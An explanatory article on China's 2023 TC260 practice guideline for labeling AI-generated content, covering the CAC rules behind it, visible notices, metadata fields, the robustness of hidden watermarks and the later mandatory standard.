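# China's 2023 practice guideline on labeling AI-generated content

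## Before August 2023: a duty to label without a set method

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical practice guideline on labeling AI-generated content on 25 August 2023. The guideline describes how organizations that offer generative AI to the public in China should mark the text, images, audio and video their services produce, using visible notices, descriptive fields in the file and watermarks hidden in the content.

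The duty to label AI-generated content predates the guideline. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, imposed it in rules that took effect in January 2023 and repeated it in rules that took effect that August. Neither set of rules specified what counted as a sufficient label.

### TC260 and the CAC

The CAC makes binding rules for online services, usually with ministries, and supervises compliance. TC260 drafts technical standards on cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. The committee dates from 15 April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, a database entry from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. That title was still the committee's English name in 2023, but by the time of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence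 Services* (2024), "Cybersecurity" had replaced "Information Security".

TC260 and the CAC have close ties. SESEC (2024), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes TC260 as working under the leadership of the CAC, the Standardization Administration of China and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Wang Jingtao, a vice-administrator of the CAC, was the committee's chairman in December 2024, and a conference agenda from SESEC (2026) lists Wang in both posts on 31 March 2026. A company reading a TC260 document about a CAC rule can fairly assume that the CAC does not object to it. However, the CAC and the ministries, not the committee, are responsible for inspections and penalties.

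### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

The labeling duties behind the guideline come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), known in English as the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The CAC issued the provisions with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23 defines "deep synthesis" as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Its examples include question-and-answer dialogue, face swapping, music generation and photo restoration, so the provisions covered chatbots and image generators from the start.

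Article 16 applies to everything that people generate or edit with a service, whether or not it is likely to deceive. A generated wallpaper pattern needs a label as much as a fake photograph of a politician does. The provider must use technical measures to add a label that does not interfere with users' use, and must keep logs as other laws require. The label does not have to be invisible.

Article 17 adds a second, conspicuous label where a service could lead the public to confuse or mistake what they are seeing or hearing. The provider must put it in a reasonable position or area of the content and alert the public to the deep synthesis. The article lists the services concerned:

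- services that imitate a human being to generate or edit text, such as chatbots and writing assistants;
- services that synthesize or imitate voices, or that edit speech so as to change a person's identifying features significantly;
- services that generate images or video of people, or edit them to the same effect, including face generation, face swapping and the manipulation of faces or poses;
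- services that generate or edit realistic immersive scenes;
- other services that generate content or significantly alter it.

A provider whose service is not on the list need only give users a way to add a conspicuous label and tell them they can use it. This lighter duty seems to cover little, since the last item on the list includes every service that generates content. It might apply to minor editing tools, or perhaps to services whose output would fool nobody, as the wording permits either reading.

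The English translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, differs from the Chinese in two ways. The third item has "virtual persons" where the Chinese has images and video of people, including real ones. The translation also uses "symbols" in Article 16 and "label" in Article 17, where the Chinese uses one word for both, 标识, which is also in the title of the 2023 guideline.

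Article 18 prohibits any organization or individual, including users and outsiders as well as providers, from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal the marks that Articles 16 and 17 require. Under Article 22, providers and their technical suppliers face punishment under other laws, with heavier penalties for serious consequences. However, an ordinary user who removes a label faces no specific penalty unless the act also breaks public-security or criminal law.

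### The Interim Measures

The second set of rules was the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other government bodies. They took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 12, a single sentence, requires providers to label generated images, video and other content in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. It creates no label of its own, so the substance of the duty stayed in Articles 16 and 17 of those provisions, and it does not clarify what was vague in them.

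The Interim Measures changed which companies had to label AI-generated content. The Deep Synthesis Provisions distinguish service providers from "technical supporters", who supply technology to those services, and place the labeling duties on the providers alone. The Interim Measures define a provider as any organization or individual that uses generative AI to offer such services, including through a programming interface. A firm that rents out its model to other firms' apps looks like a technical supporter under the older rules but can be a provider under the newer ones.

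Luo and Dan (2023), two lawyers at Covington & Burling, noticed this difficulty within days in *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg*. They wrote that the developer of a foundation model and the company offering a service to consumers could both fall under the Measures, which do not divide the compliance work between them. The division matters for labels because the model's developer is usually best placed to watermark an image as the model produces it, while only the company that runs the app controls the notice on the screen.

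Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public within China. They exempt companies, industry associations, schools, research institutes, public cultural bodies and professional institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, credit this exemption to public comments on the April 2023 draft. In their view, it greatly lightened the burden on model research and eased the worries of companies that wanted to use AI internally.

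Luo and Dan were less sure of the boundary. The Measures do not define "to the public", and the lawyers expected regulators to interpret the phrase case by case and the limits of internal use to become less clear. If a bank gives its staff a chatbot that drafts letters to customers, for example, the chatbot is internal but the letters go out to the public, and Article 2 does not make clear whether they need a label. Internal use is also exempt only from the Interim Measures. The Deep Synthesis Provisions separately cover any internet information service in China that uses deep synthesis.

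If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have the relevant bodies take technical and other measures against it, which in practice could mean blocking. For providers generally, Article 21 refers to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws set no applicable penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction by a deadline. They can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make the correction or the case is serious.

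### What the rules left open

In mid-August 2023, providers had a legal duty to label AI-generated content and could face suspension if they ignored it, but they had very little guidance on how to label.

| Point | What the rules required | What they left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | An alert to the public about deep synthesis (Article 17) | The words themselves, and whether "AI" alone was enough |
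| Size | A "conspicuous" label (Article 17) | Any minimum height, area or contrast |
| Position | A "reasonable" position or area (Article 17) | Corner, caption or background, and how long a notice stays in a video |
| Watermark content | A label added by technical measures (Article 16) | Whether to hide it, what information to put in it and who should be able to read it |
| File format | No specific requirement | Whether to add a field to the file's metadata, and in what syntax |

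Luo and Dan thought some provisions in the Measures might be deliberately vague to leave room for later guidance. Waiting for that guidance mattered little for visible labels, because a reader can understand "AI-generated" and "made by artificial intelligence" equally well. But if every provider invents its own watermark and metadata field for software to read, each company can recognize only its own output, and a platform or regulator checking an unknown image would have to try every company's detector in turn.

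### The legal force of a practice guideline

SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), an English translation of the statute, lists five kinds of standard: national, industry, local, social organization and enterprise. National standards are either mandatory, which companies must implement, or recommended, which the state "encourages" them to adopt.

Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that the numbers of mandatory standards usually begin with GB, short for *guobiao* or "national standard", and those of recommended standards with GB/T. The same commentary says that a GB standard has almost the same authority as laws and regulations, and can matter more to compliance staff in practice because it contains the detail. The statute supports the claim about authority. Article 25 prohibits making, selling, importing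 or supplying a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, and Articles 36 and 37 add civil liability, administrative penalties and an entry in the offender's credit record. Article 10 reserves mandatory standards for matters like health, safety, national security and the basic needs of economic and social management.

A recommended standard can also acquire some force. Companies must disclose which standards they follow, and Article 36 makes a company liable under civil law if its product falls short of the standard it has disclosed.

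TC260's secretariat issues practice guidelines, which are not on the statute's list. The foreword to TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guideline on the secure use of AI, describes the series as standards-related technical documents meant to publicize cybersecurity standards and offer practical guidance. A company does not break the law merely by departing from a practice guideline.

Some early commentary overstated the labeling guideline's rank. Luo and Dan called the draft a national standard, and Covington's blog, Inside Privacy (2023), called the final text the "Tagging Standard" for short in its summary. According to the full Chinese title, reproduced in Mok (2023), *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Practice Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards*, the document is a practice guideline issued by the secretariat.

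The guideline mattered because it was TC260's own account of how to comply with Article 12 of the Interim Measures, which bound providers whether or not they followed the guideline. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, summarizes the guideline's purpose as guiding providers and assisting regulatory oversight, so an inspector could use it to judge a provider's labels. A provider with a different design would have had to argue that its label was still conspicuous and reasonably placed, which was possible but more work than copying the recommended design. Inside Privacy called enforcement against the different companies involved uncertain at the time.

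The guideline's document number is probably TC260-PG-20233A. The committee's numbers consist of a prefix, the year, a serial number and the letter A, as in TC260-PG-20211A, a 2021 guideline on the ethical risks of AI. Inside Privacy gives neither a number nor a list of drafters for the 2023 guideline. The 2026 draft gives some idea of who writes such documents. Its drafters include a technical center of the CAC and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, along with Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group, companies whose own products must comply.

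### Seventeen days from draft to final text

TC260 published the draft on 8 August 2023 and closed the consultation on 11 August. Digital Policy Alert and Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), a law firm's note, give both dates, though Luo and Dan date the draft to 7 August. The final text followed on 25 August. The Interim Measures had taken three months to go from public draft to publication.

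The guideline was probably rushed because the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. It still came ten days after that date, and seven and a half months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect. The three-day comment period also gave companies very little time to test a watermarking rule and send in objections. The minimum size of the visible notice, one of the draft's central figures, is the same in Akin's account of the draft and in Inside Privacy's account of the final version.

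The final guideline covers text, images, audio and video. It applies to service providers as defined in the Interim Measures, including those that offer their services through programming interfaces. A later mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, extended labeling rules to social media platforms and other services that only carry the content.

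## August 2023: visible labels and file metadata

Under the guideline, ordinary users see a short notice such as "Generated by AI". Its usual English name is "prompt text", where "prompt" means a reminder, not what a user types into a chatbot.

### Chat windows and other display areas

Providers that display AI-generated content should either show prompt text constantly or spread an explicit watermark evenly across the background. According to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), the prompt text can go below the output area or below the input box. A single line in either place covers the whole conversation, so a chatbot does not need a notice after every answer.

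An explicit watermark is semi-transparent text in the interface or its background. Users should be able to make it out, but it should not affect their experience of the service. The guideline gives 90% transparency as an example, so a provider could use darker text. At 90%, black letters on a white page appear light gray, about 230 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Large letters in that shade are legible but easy to ignore.

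The term "explicit watermark" is narrower than "explicit label", which appears in GB 45438-2025, the later mandatory standard. In Geopolitechs' translation, an explicit label is any label that users can perceive, including sounds and graphics.

Prompt text and the explicit watermark are both ways to provide the conspicuous label in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The condition about user experience resembles Article 16's rule that a label must not interfere with use. It is hard to satisfy both articles with one faint watermark, because text at 90% transparency won't disturb users, but an inspector could reasonably doubt that it is conspicuous. Prompt text was safer for a provider worried about this.

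### The size rule for images and video

On images and video, the provider should put prompt text in the picture itself, preferably in a corner. The text should cover at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels tall. Akin describes the draft as placing the text in "the four corners of the screen", but the drafters more likely meant any one corner than all four.

Both English summaries refer to the "screen". For a downloadable image, this presumably means the picture, since a provider cannot know what size screen someone will later view it on.

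A full high-definition frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, or 2,073,600 pixels in total. The 0.3% area requirement therefore comes to about 6,221 pixels, for example a strip 311 pixels wide and 20 high. That strip spans about a sixth of the frame's width and just under 2% of its height.

Because of the "or", a notice that is 20 pixels tall does not also have to be 311 pixels wide. Chinese characters are roughly square, so the six-character notice 人工智能生成 ("generated by artificial intelligence") is about 120 pixels wide at that height. It covers about 2,400 pixels, or 0.12% of the frame. This is well under half the area threshold, but the notice still complies because it meets the height threshold.

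The easier of the two tests depends on the size of the picture. For the same six characters, the arithmetic works out as follows:

| Picture (pixels) | 0.3% of the picture (square pixels) | Character height needed to cover 0.3% | Smallest height that passes either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 786 | 12 | 12 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 3,146 | 23 | 20 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 6,221 | 33 | 20 |
| 3840 × 2160 | 24,883 | 65 | 20 |

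The area test permits characters shorter than 20 pixels on small images, and the height test permits a notice that is tiny relative to the picture on large ones. If a phone shrinks the largest frame in the table to a width of 1,080 pixels, a 20-pixel character would be less than 6 pixels tall, too small to read. The provider would have followed the guideline's figure but might still have broken Article 17, which, unlike the guideline, is binding and requires a conspicuous label. A careful provider would have aimed for 0.3% of the area on large pictures and ignored the 20-pixel option.

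The guideline also seems to leave contrast and duration open. Inside Privacy mentions no minimum contrast, so white text on a pale sky could meet the size rule. It also mentions no required duration for the notice in a video. Akin describes the draft's text as "continuously displayed" where AI-generated content appears, which suggests the whole video, but in the final version the requirement for a constant notice applies to display areas.

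The guideline went further than Article 17 in one respect. Inside Privacy's account of the picture rule includes no exception for images that would mislead nobody, so a provider following the rule would print "Generated by AI" even on a wallpaper pattern, where an invisible label would satisfy Article 16. However, the provider would not have to judge whether each image could mislead people.

### When an AI takes over from a person

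When a service switches from a human to an AI in a way that could confuse users, the guideline calls for a clear written or spoken notice, such as "Service provided by AI". For example, a chatbot might take over an airline customer's chat when the employee handling it goes off shift.

When a service switches from a member of staff to an AI, the notice has to appear at the moment of the change. A permanent "Generated by AI" line under the chat window would not work well, since it would be false while the member of staff was typing. On a telephone line, the notice would have to be spoken. Inside Privacy describes no equivalent notice for a switch from an AI to a person, where a mistake presumably does less harm.

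The handover notice also serves Article 17, though less directly than the others. The article requires a label on generated content, whereas the notice tells users about the service and leaves individual messages unmarked. Both are meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a human.

### Metadata in saved files

File metadata are descriptive fields that software stores in a file alongside its content. For example, a photograph's metadata often include the camera model and the date. Most people never see these fields because they have to open the file's properties or use a special tool to read them.

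When a service saves AI-generated content as a file, the guideline calls for an extra field in this format:

`AIGC: {"ServiceProvider": value1, "Time": value2, "ContentID": value3}`

"AIGC" is short for AI-generated content. The rest resembles JSON, a common text format for exchanging data that pairs each name with a value. "ServiceProvider" identifies the organization or person offering the service. "Time" is presumably when the service generated the content, and "ContentID" identifies the individual item. The guideline restricts the length and format of each value, according to Inside Privacy, which does not list the limits.

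The following entry is an illustration. The company and all three values are invented, and the guideline may prescribe a different way of writing the time:

`AIGC: {"ServiceProvider": "Example AI Company", "Time": "2023-09-01 10:30:00", "ContentID": "IMG-000127"}`

The field closely fits Article 16 because the provider adds it by technical means and it does not interfere with use of the file. It also makes the logs that Article 16 requires more useful, because an investigator who finds the entry above knows which company to approach and which item to ask about, and can use the recorded time to narrow the search. The entry does not identify the user who made the image, so the investigator would need the provider's records to find out who it was.

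The identifier is of little use without the provider's help. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements*, a news media standards body's commentary on the later Chinese rules, notes that there is no globally recognized way to identify individual pieces of content by number. Two companies could both issue "IMG-000127". If a provider closes down or deletes its records, the number can no longer be looked up.

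The format also differed from the one used outside China. IPTC describes its Digital Source Type field as the global standard for identifying AI-generated images and video, and lists Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google among its users. Software that checks only that field would miss an AIGC entry, so a company serving users both in China and abroad would have to write both fields into its files.

A more serious weakness is that the three values do not prove who wrote them. Anyone with a metadata editor could add an AIGC entry to a genuine photograph, or enter a competitor's name as the provider. C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from, uses digitally signed metadata, so software can check whether anyone has altered the record since it was signed. But OpenAI, which uses C2PA in its products, cautions that such signals do not guarantee that content is accurate or unedited.

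### Which labels each medium gets

The table lists the guideline's labels for each medium, as Inside Privacy summarizes them. The last row gives the article of the Deep Synthesis Provisions that each label appears to serve.

| Medium | Prompt text | Explicit watermark | Implicit watermark | File metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | In the display area | In the display area, instead of prompt text | No | Yes, if saved as a file |
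| Image | In the picture, preferably in a corner | In the display area only | Yes | Yes, if saved as a file |
| Audio | In the display area only; no audible notice | In the display area only | Yes | Yes, if saved as a file |
| Video | In the picture, preferably in a corner | In the display area only | Yes | Yes, if saved as a file |
| Article served | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 |

An implicit watermark is a mark in image, sound or video data that people cannot perceive but software can detect. The guideline does not call for one in text, probably because hiding a mark in a sentence is much harder. A program can slightly change an image's millions of color values without anyone noticing, but a changed word is visible and may alter the meaning. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, that copying and pasting or retyping defeats older kinds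 of text watermark.

Inside Privacy mentions no audible label for generated sound. When an app plays a synthetic voice, the rule on display areas presumably applies and the listener can read a notice on the screen, but someone who receives the same recording as a file or hears it over the telephone gets no warning. This is hard to explain, because Article 17's requirement for conspicuous labels expressly covers services that synthesize or imitate voices, and an inaudible watermark does not meet it.

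The CAC and three other bodies addressed this gap in March 2025 by issuing the Labeling Measures, which are binding. Article 4, as reprinted in *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, requires a spoken or rhythmic cue at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of the audio.

### Copying, screenshots and re-saving

Text loses its labels most easily. If a student pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay, the prompt text and the background watermark stay behind in the chat window, because neither is part of the answer. If the service exported the answer as a document, copying the text into another document leaves the metadata behind. The pasted text then has no label for a teacher to check. The guideline's labels for text therefore inform almost nobody except the person using the chatbot, who usually already knows that the text is AI-generated.

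Article 18's ban on removing labels does not help much here, because it covers removal by "technical means", and ordinary copying of a paragraph hardly seems to count.

A screenshot is a new file with its own metadata, so a screenshot of a generated image keeps the notice in the corner but loses the AIGC field. A screenshot of a conversation shows the line of prompt text below the input box only if the person captures that part of the window. An explicit watermark runs across the whole background, so a screenshot of a single answer will usually contain some of it, which is a good reason to use one even though it is faint.

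The corner notice is easy to crop out. Trimming 30 rows of pixels from the bottom of a 1080-row frame can remove a 20-pixel notice near the edge while losing less than 3% of the picture. Placing the text nearer the middle would prevent this but would spoil the image for honest users, which may be why the guideline recommends corners.

When someone re-saves a file, the visible notice remains because it is part of the picture, though heavy compression can blur small characters. The metadata may be lost, because some programs drop unfamiliar fields and a new file format may have no suitable place for them. Ren and colleagues report that JPEG compression, the usual way of making image files smaller, can also damage implicit watermarks in images, and that format conversion can damage those in audio.

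The visible label "Generated by AI" warns viewers but does not name the service, so an investigator who has only a screenshot cannot tell from the label which company to ask. The original file's metadata names the provider, but few viewers will open it. If the screenshot has also been cropped to remove the label, the investigator must rely on the implicit watermark, which should contain at least the provider's name but may no longer be readable.

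## August 2023: watermarks hidden in images, audio and video

The guideline calls for implicit watermarks in images, video and audio. These watermarks are part of the content itself, unlike metadata. How much editing they survive depends on the method, and the guideline gives providers a wide choice of methods.

### How software hides and reads a mark

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a watermarking system as an embedder, a key and a detector. The embedder changes the content slightly, and the secret key determines where and how. The detector uses the same key or a related one to find the mark or to read a message stored in it as a string of bits (zeros and ones).

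According to Inside Privacy, image watermarks should use "spatial or transform domain methods". A spatial method changes pixel values directly. The equivalent for sound is a time-domain method, which changes a digital recording's samples, measurements taken thousands of times a second. A transform method converts the picture or sound into frequency components, changes some of them and converts them all back. In a picture, low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies represent fine detail.

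The simplest spatial method, least-significant-bit embedding, makes a pixel's value odd to store a 1 and even to store a 0. For example, if four neighboring gray pixels have the values 100, 104, 110 and 114, the embedder hides the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 by changing the values to 101, 104, 111 and 115.

A simple transform method stores a single bit across all four pixels. It subtracts the average of the left-hand pair (102) from the average of the right-hand pair (112) and moves the difference, 10, to a multiple of 8. An odd multiple means 1 and an even multiple means 0. To hide a 1, the embedder changes the pixels to 101, 105, 109 and 113, which makes the difference 8.

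Now suppose that someone re-saves the image, and compression alters the four pixels by +2, −1, −1 and +1:

| Step | Spatial method | Transform method |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bits | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Pixels after embedding | 101, 104, 111, 115 | 101, 105, 109, 113 |
| Pixels after re-saving | 103, 103, 110, 116 | 103, 104, 108, 114 |
| Detector's reading | 1, 1, 0, 0 (three errors) | Difference of 7.5, nearest to 8, so 1 (correct) |

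The transform method works here because the small changes partly cancel out in the averages, and the step of 8 is large enough to absorb the remaining error. However, the four pixels hold only one bit instead of four. Real systems use more elaborate transforms, such as wavelets or the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses.

Cao's 2025 survey, *Watermarking for AI Content Detection*, reaches a similar conclusion about real methods. Spatial methods need little computation but are vulnerable to compression, filtering and noise, while frequency methods resist compression better. In audio, frequency-based marks resist MP3 compression well, and time-domain marks are more vulnerable to changes in speed.

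*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) reports tests in which blurring an image erased marks made with transform methods (DCT and wavelet) as completely as least-significant-bit marks. Spread-spectrum marks, which distribute a faint pattern over many values, kept high success rates after resizing. The guideline's wording permits all of these methods, so it does little to steer providers away from the fragile ones.

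### The provider's name and the extraction tool

The watermark must contain at least the service provider's name, and the provider must have an interface or tool that can extract it from the service's own output. Commercial tools of this kind exist in China. Alibaba Cloud's help page *Digital watermarks (invisible watermarks)* describes hiding custom text in a video and extracting it later to show who owns the copyright.

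Unlike the metadata field, the name alone does not identify the individual item. A provider could add an item number, since the name is only the minimum.

Inside Privacy mentions no duty to share the extraction tool with platforms or the public. Ren and colleagues found that existing methods tend to require the original decoder or similar knowledge, and they list publicly detectable watermarks as future research. Providers also have a reason to keep a detector private, because an attacker could use it to check whether they had removed the watermark.

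### Cropped images

Any area that covers more than 50% of an original generated image and measures at least 384 × 384 pixels should contain the full watermark. Inside Privacy gives no worked examples, so the figures below are calculations from the rule and assume rectangular crops.

A 1024 × 1024 image has 1,048,576 pixels, half of which is 524,288. The smallest square crop that must contain the full mark is therefore 725 pixels a side, or 525,625 pixels in all.

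For square images under about 543 pixels a side, the 384-pixel minimum instead determines the smallest square crop that the rule covers. In a 512 × 512 image, that crop is 384 pixels a side, or 56% of the picture. An image less than 384 pixels wide or high has no qualifying crop, so the crop rule doesn't apply, but the provider must still watermark the image.

The provider has to spread the mark across the image or repeat it, because a single mark in the middle would not satisfy the rule. In a 1024 × 1024 image, the left 513 columns and the right 513 columns each make up just over half the picture but share only two columns. If the provider repeats the mark in tiles and the detector needs one unbroken tile, tiles of 192 × 192 pixels are small enough for an image of any size, because any 384-pixel stretch contains a whole tile.

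Researchers now test harsher crops than the guideline's limit. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested center crops that kept 90%, 70% and 50% of each side. The 70% crop leaves 49% of the area, almost exactly the guideline's limit, and the 50% crop leaves a quarter.

### Short excerpts of video and audio

Any continuous 5 seconds of an original generated video should contain the full watermark, as should any continuous 10 seconds of original audio. If copies of the watermark run end to end and the detector needs one unbroken copy, each copy can last at most 2.5 seconds in video and 5 seconds in audio, because an excerpt that begins just after one copy starts must run to the end of the next to include a whole one. A detector that could join the end of one copy to the start of the next would allow copies twice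 as long.

A video can also carry the whole message in every frame. *Video Signature* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this design because people can drop or reorder frames. It hides 48 bits in each frame, and the detector takes a majority vote across frames. In tests on 200 videos from each of two generators, with 16 frames per video, the detector recovered 99.2% of the bits for one generator and 99.9% for the other. Such a method makes the 5-second rule easy to meet, since one readable frame is enough.

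A clip shorter than five seconds contains no five-second segment, so the provider presumably only has to make sure that the clip as a whole contains the mark.

### Room for a provider's name

In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, a Latin letter or a space takes 8 bits and a common Chinese character takes 24. The name "Example AI Company" has 18 characters, so it needs 144 bits. A Chinese company name of 12 common characters needs 288 bits.

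WavMark, a published audio watermark, can encode up to 32 bits per second of audio, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. At that rate, the English name takes 4.5 seconds and just fits in a 5-second copy. The Chinese name takes 9 seconds and fits in the 10-second excerpt only if the detector can join two partial copies.

These estimates are generous, because a reliable system uses some of its bits to correct errors. TrustMark, an image watermark, carries 100 bits in the version Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, but only 61 are available for the message. The audio watermarks WavMark and AudioSeal carried 16 bits each in the same benchmark, enough for two Latin letters.

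A provider could save space by embedding a short code. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 companies, but someone would have to keep a register matching codes to companies. Inside Privacy mentions no such register and does not indicate whether a code would count as a name.

### Compression, resizing and re-recording

The rules on crops and excerpts apply to original output. Inside Privacy mentions no maximum error rate and no test of whether the watermark can still be read after someone compresses or resizes the file, or re-records it from a screen or loudspeaker. The lack of such a test is the guideline's largest omission on watermarks, because messaging apps and social media platforms routinely compress uploads.

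Engineers already had tests of this kind. In 2013, the Japanese engineering society IEICE drew up *Watermark Criteria for Videos*, in which the tester first compresses the marked video to less than a hundredth of its original size, then decodes it and converts it to an analog signal and back. Fritz suggests a similar test for AI-generated images, using JPEG compression at quality 75 and 50, blurring, resizing and cropping. After each change, the tester measures again how often the detector finds real marks and how often it reports false ones.

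Kazempourradi and colleagues set a minimum that watermarks should survive in each medium, namely JPEG compression at quality 75, MP3 compression at 128 kilobits a second and a common H.264 video setting. They consider a watermark that does not survive these everyday settings of little use for tracing content. In 2023, a provider could have met every figure in the guideline with a watermark that was lost the first time the file was uploaded.

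### How well watermarks survive

The best recent image watermarks usually remain detectable after an image is altered. Google's paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that its SynthID-O system detected more than 97% of marked images on average under worst-case alterations, with the detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. That was more than 17 percentage points higher than the other methods in the comparison.

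Other methods did worse. In *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, TrustMark succeeded in 903 of 1,097 cases (about 82%) after resizing. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) tests a mark that works on separate blocks of an image and reports a score of 0.83 after heavy JPEG compression (quality 30), where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At 0.83, a marked image outscores an unmarked one about five times in six. That is a weak basis for accusing a company of breaking the rules, though the paper calls it good detectability.

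These results are hard to compare because each paper uses its own images and alterations, and Fritz found no unified benchmark in the field. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried to provide one. They tested 39 configurations of 12 watermarking methods on 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 video clips, with 32 routine alterations. They also tested fingerprints, which are summaries of a file's content that software looks up in a registry. When they tried both approaches on the same altered images, at least one worked on 69% of the copies.

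Neural codecs are a newer problem for audio watermarks. They compress sound into short codes and regenerate it from them, which can badly disrupt a watermark in the original waveform, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026). In *NeuMark* (2026), the watermarking methods WavMark and AudioSeal did well under ordinary processing but degraded severely after a neural codec regenerated the sound. Speed changes were difficult for every method tested.

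*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that training a watermark to withstand either of two neural codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising protection against several others, but training with Mimi did not protect against SNAC, or the reverse. Ren and colleagues also call re-recorded audio a critical challenge. These weaknesses matter more for audio than for images, because the guideline requires no audible notice that would remain if the watermark failed.

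Most of these tests cover routine processing, and deliberate removal is harder to withstand. Fritz doubts that any method could be completely robust if someone recreates the content with another generative model. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the later rules require metadata but only encourage watermarks.

### False detections

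A detector can also report a watermark in an unmarked file. In a benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, TrustMark's own detector did this for 5 to 13 of 85 unmarked images (5.9% to 15.3%), depending on the version. The researchers advise checking for the specific message the file should contain instead of accepting any message that looks valid. The guideline's arrangement suits this advice because a provider's own tool can check for that provider's name.

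The message has to be long enough, however, that unmarked files rarely match it by chance. If unmarked files produce random bits, one in 65,536 will match a given 16-bit message, or about 15 in a million. A chance match with all 144 bits of the English name above is practically impossible.

Researchers often calculate such rates because measuring them takes too many files. *WARP* (2026), an image benchmark, explains that the usual calculation treats the bits from an unmarked image as independent, and that measuring a one-in-a-million rate directly would take far more than a million images. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that showing even a rate below one in a thousand requires testing 3,688 unmarked files with no false alarms. They also found that the same file could give different bits on two types of computer because they converted colors differently. A provider's server and an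 inspector's laptop might therefore give different readings of a borderline image.

Without a shared detector, false alarms add up. A platform might check an unmarked image with 100 providers' tools, each with a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a watermark. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9.5%.

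## 2023 to 2026: from voluntary guideline to mandatory standard

### The guideline in safety assessments

Less than seven weeks after publishing the guideline, TC260 proposed making it part of the safety assessment that providers complete before applying to launch a generative AI service. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), released on 11 October, required providers to label images, video and other content according to the guideline, which it cites as TC260-PG-20233A. Providers had to follow the guideline's rules on notices in display areas, prompt text on images and video, hidden watermarks, file metadata and labels for "special service scenarios", presumably the handover from a person to an AI.

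Under the draft, a provider had to mark each clause "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and send the regulator its results and evidence. A provider using a different watermark could report that it did not conform, then prove that its method had the same safety effect. The guideline would have remained advisory in name, but any provider that departed from it would have had to justify this in writing before launch.

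TC260 removed the reference from the final version, dated 29 February 2024. The labeling clause now requires only that labels meet national rules and national standards, and the guideline is neither. In the Chinese text, the guideline appears only as the first item in the list of references. The document does not explain the change. Perhaps the committee did not want a filing requirement to depend on an advisory document, but that is a guess.

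The labeling clause still counted in the assessment. It uses the Chinese word for "shall", so a provider that failed it could no longer report that it fully met the requirements. The guideline probably kept some influence because assessors who wanted figures had few other sources. The national rules of the time contained no sizes or file formats, and the mandatory standard was a year away. Conventus Law (2024), a legal news site, describes labeling as a critical item when regulators reviewed filings and security assessments, though it does not say which criteria they used.

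### The drafts of September 2024

The CAC published drafts of the Labeling Measures and the mandatory standard on 14 September 2024. The public had 30 days to comment on the Measures and 60 on the standard, compared with three days for the guideline. The drafts required metadata but only encouraged watermarks, so the CAC had decided to relax the watermark rule before the consultation began.

Ma Ce, an internet lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *China Proposes Mandatory Labeling of AI-Generated Content* (2024), thought the drafts did not clearly define which content needed a label and that adding metadata correctly would be technically difficult. Sixth Tone also noted that the drafts specified no penalties. According to SESEC's *China's Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*, European companies asked how to label content that is only partly AI-generated and how to distinguish between definite,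 possible and suspected AI-generated content.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other bodies published the final Measures on 14 March 2025 in the *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025). The Measures do not resolve most of these objections. Article 3 defines AI-generated content as information "generated and synthesized" with AI but sets no threshold for mixed work, so a photographer who uses AI to remove a lamp post from a picture still cannot tell from the definition whether the picture needs a label. Article 13 leaves penalties to existing laws and rules.

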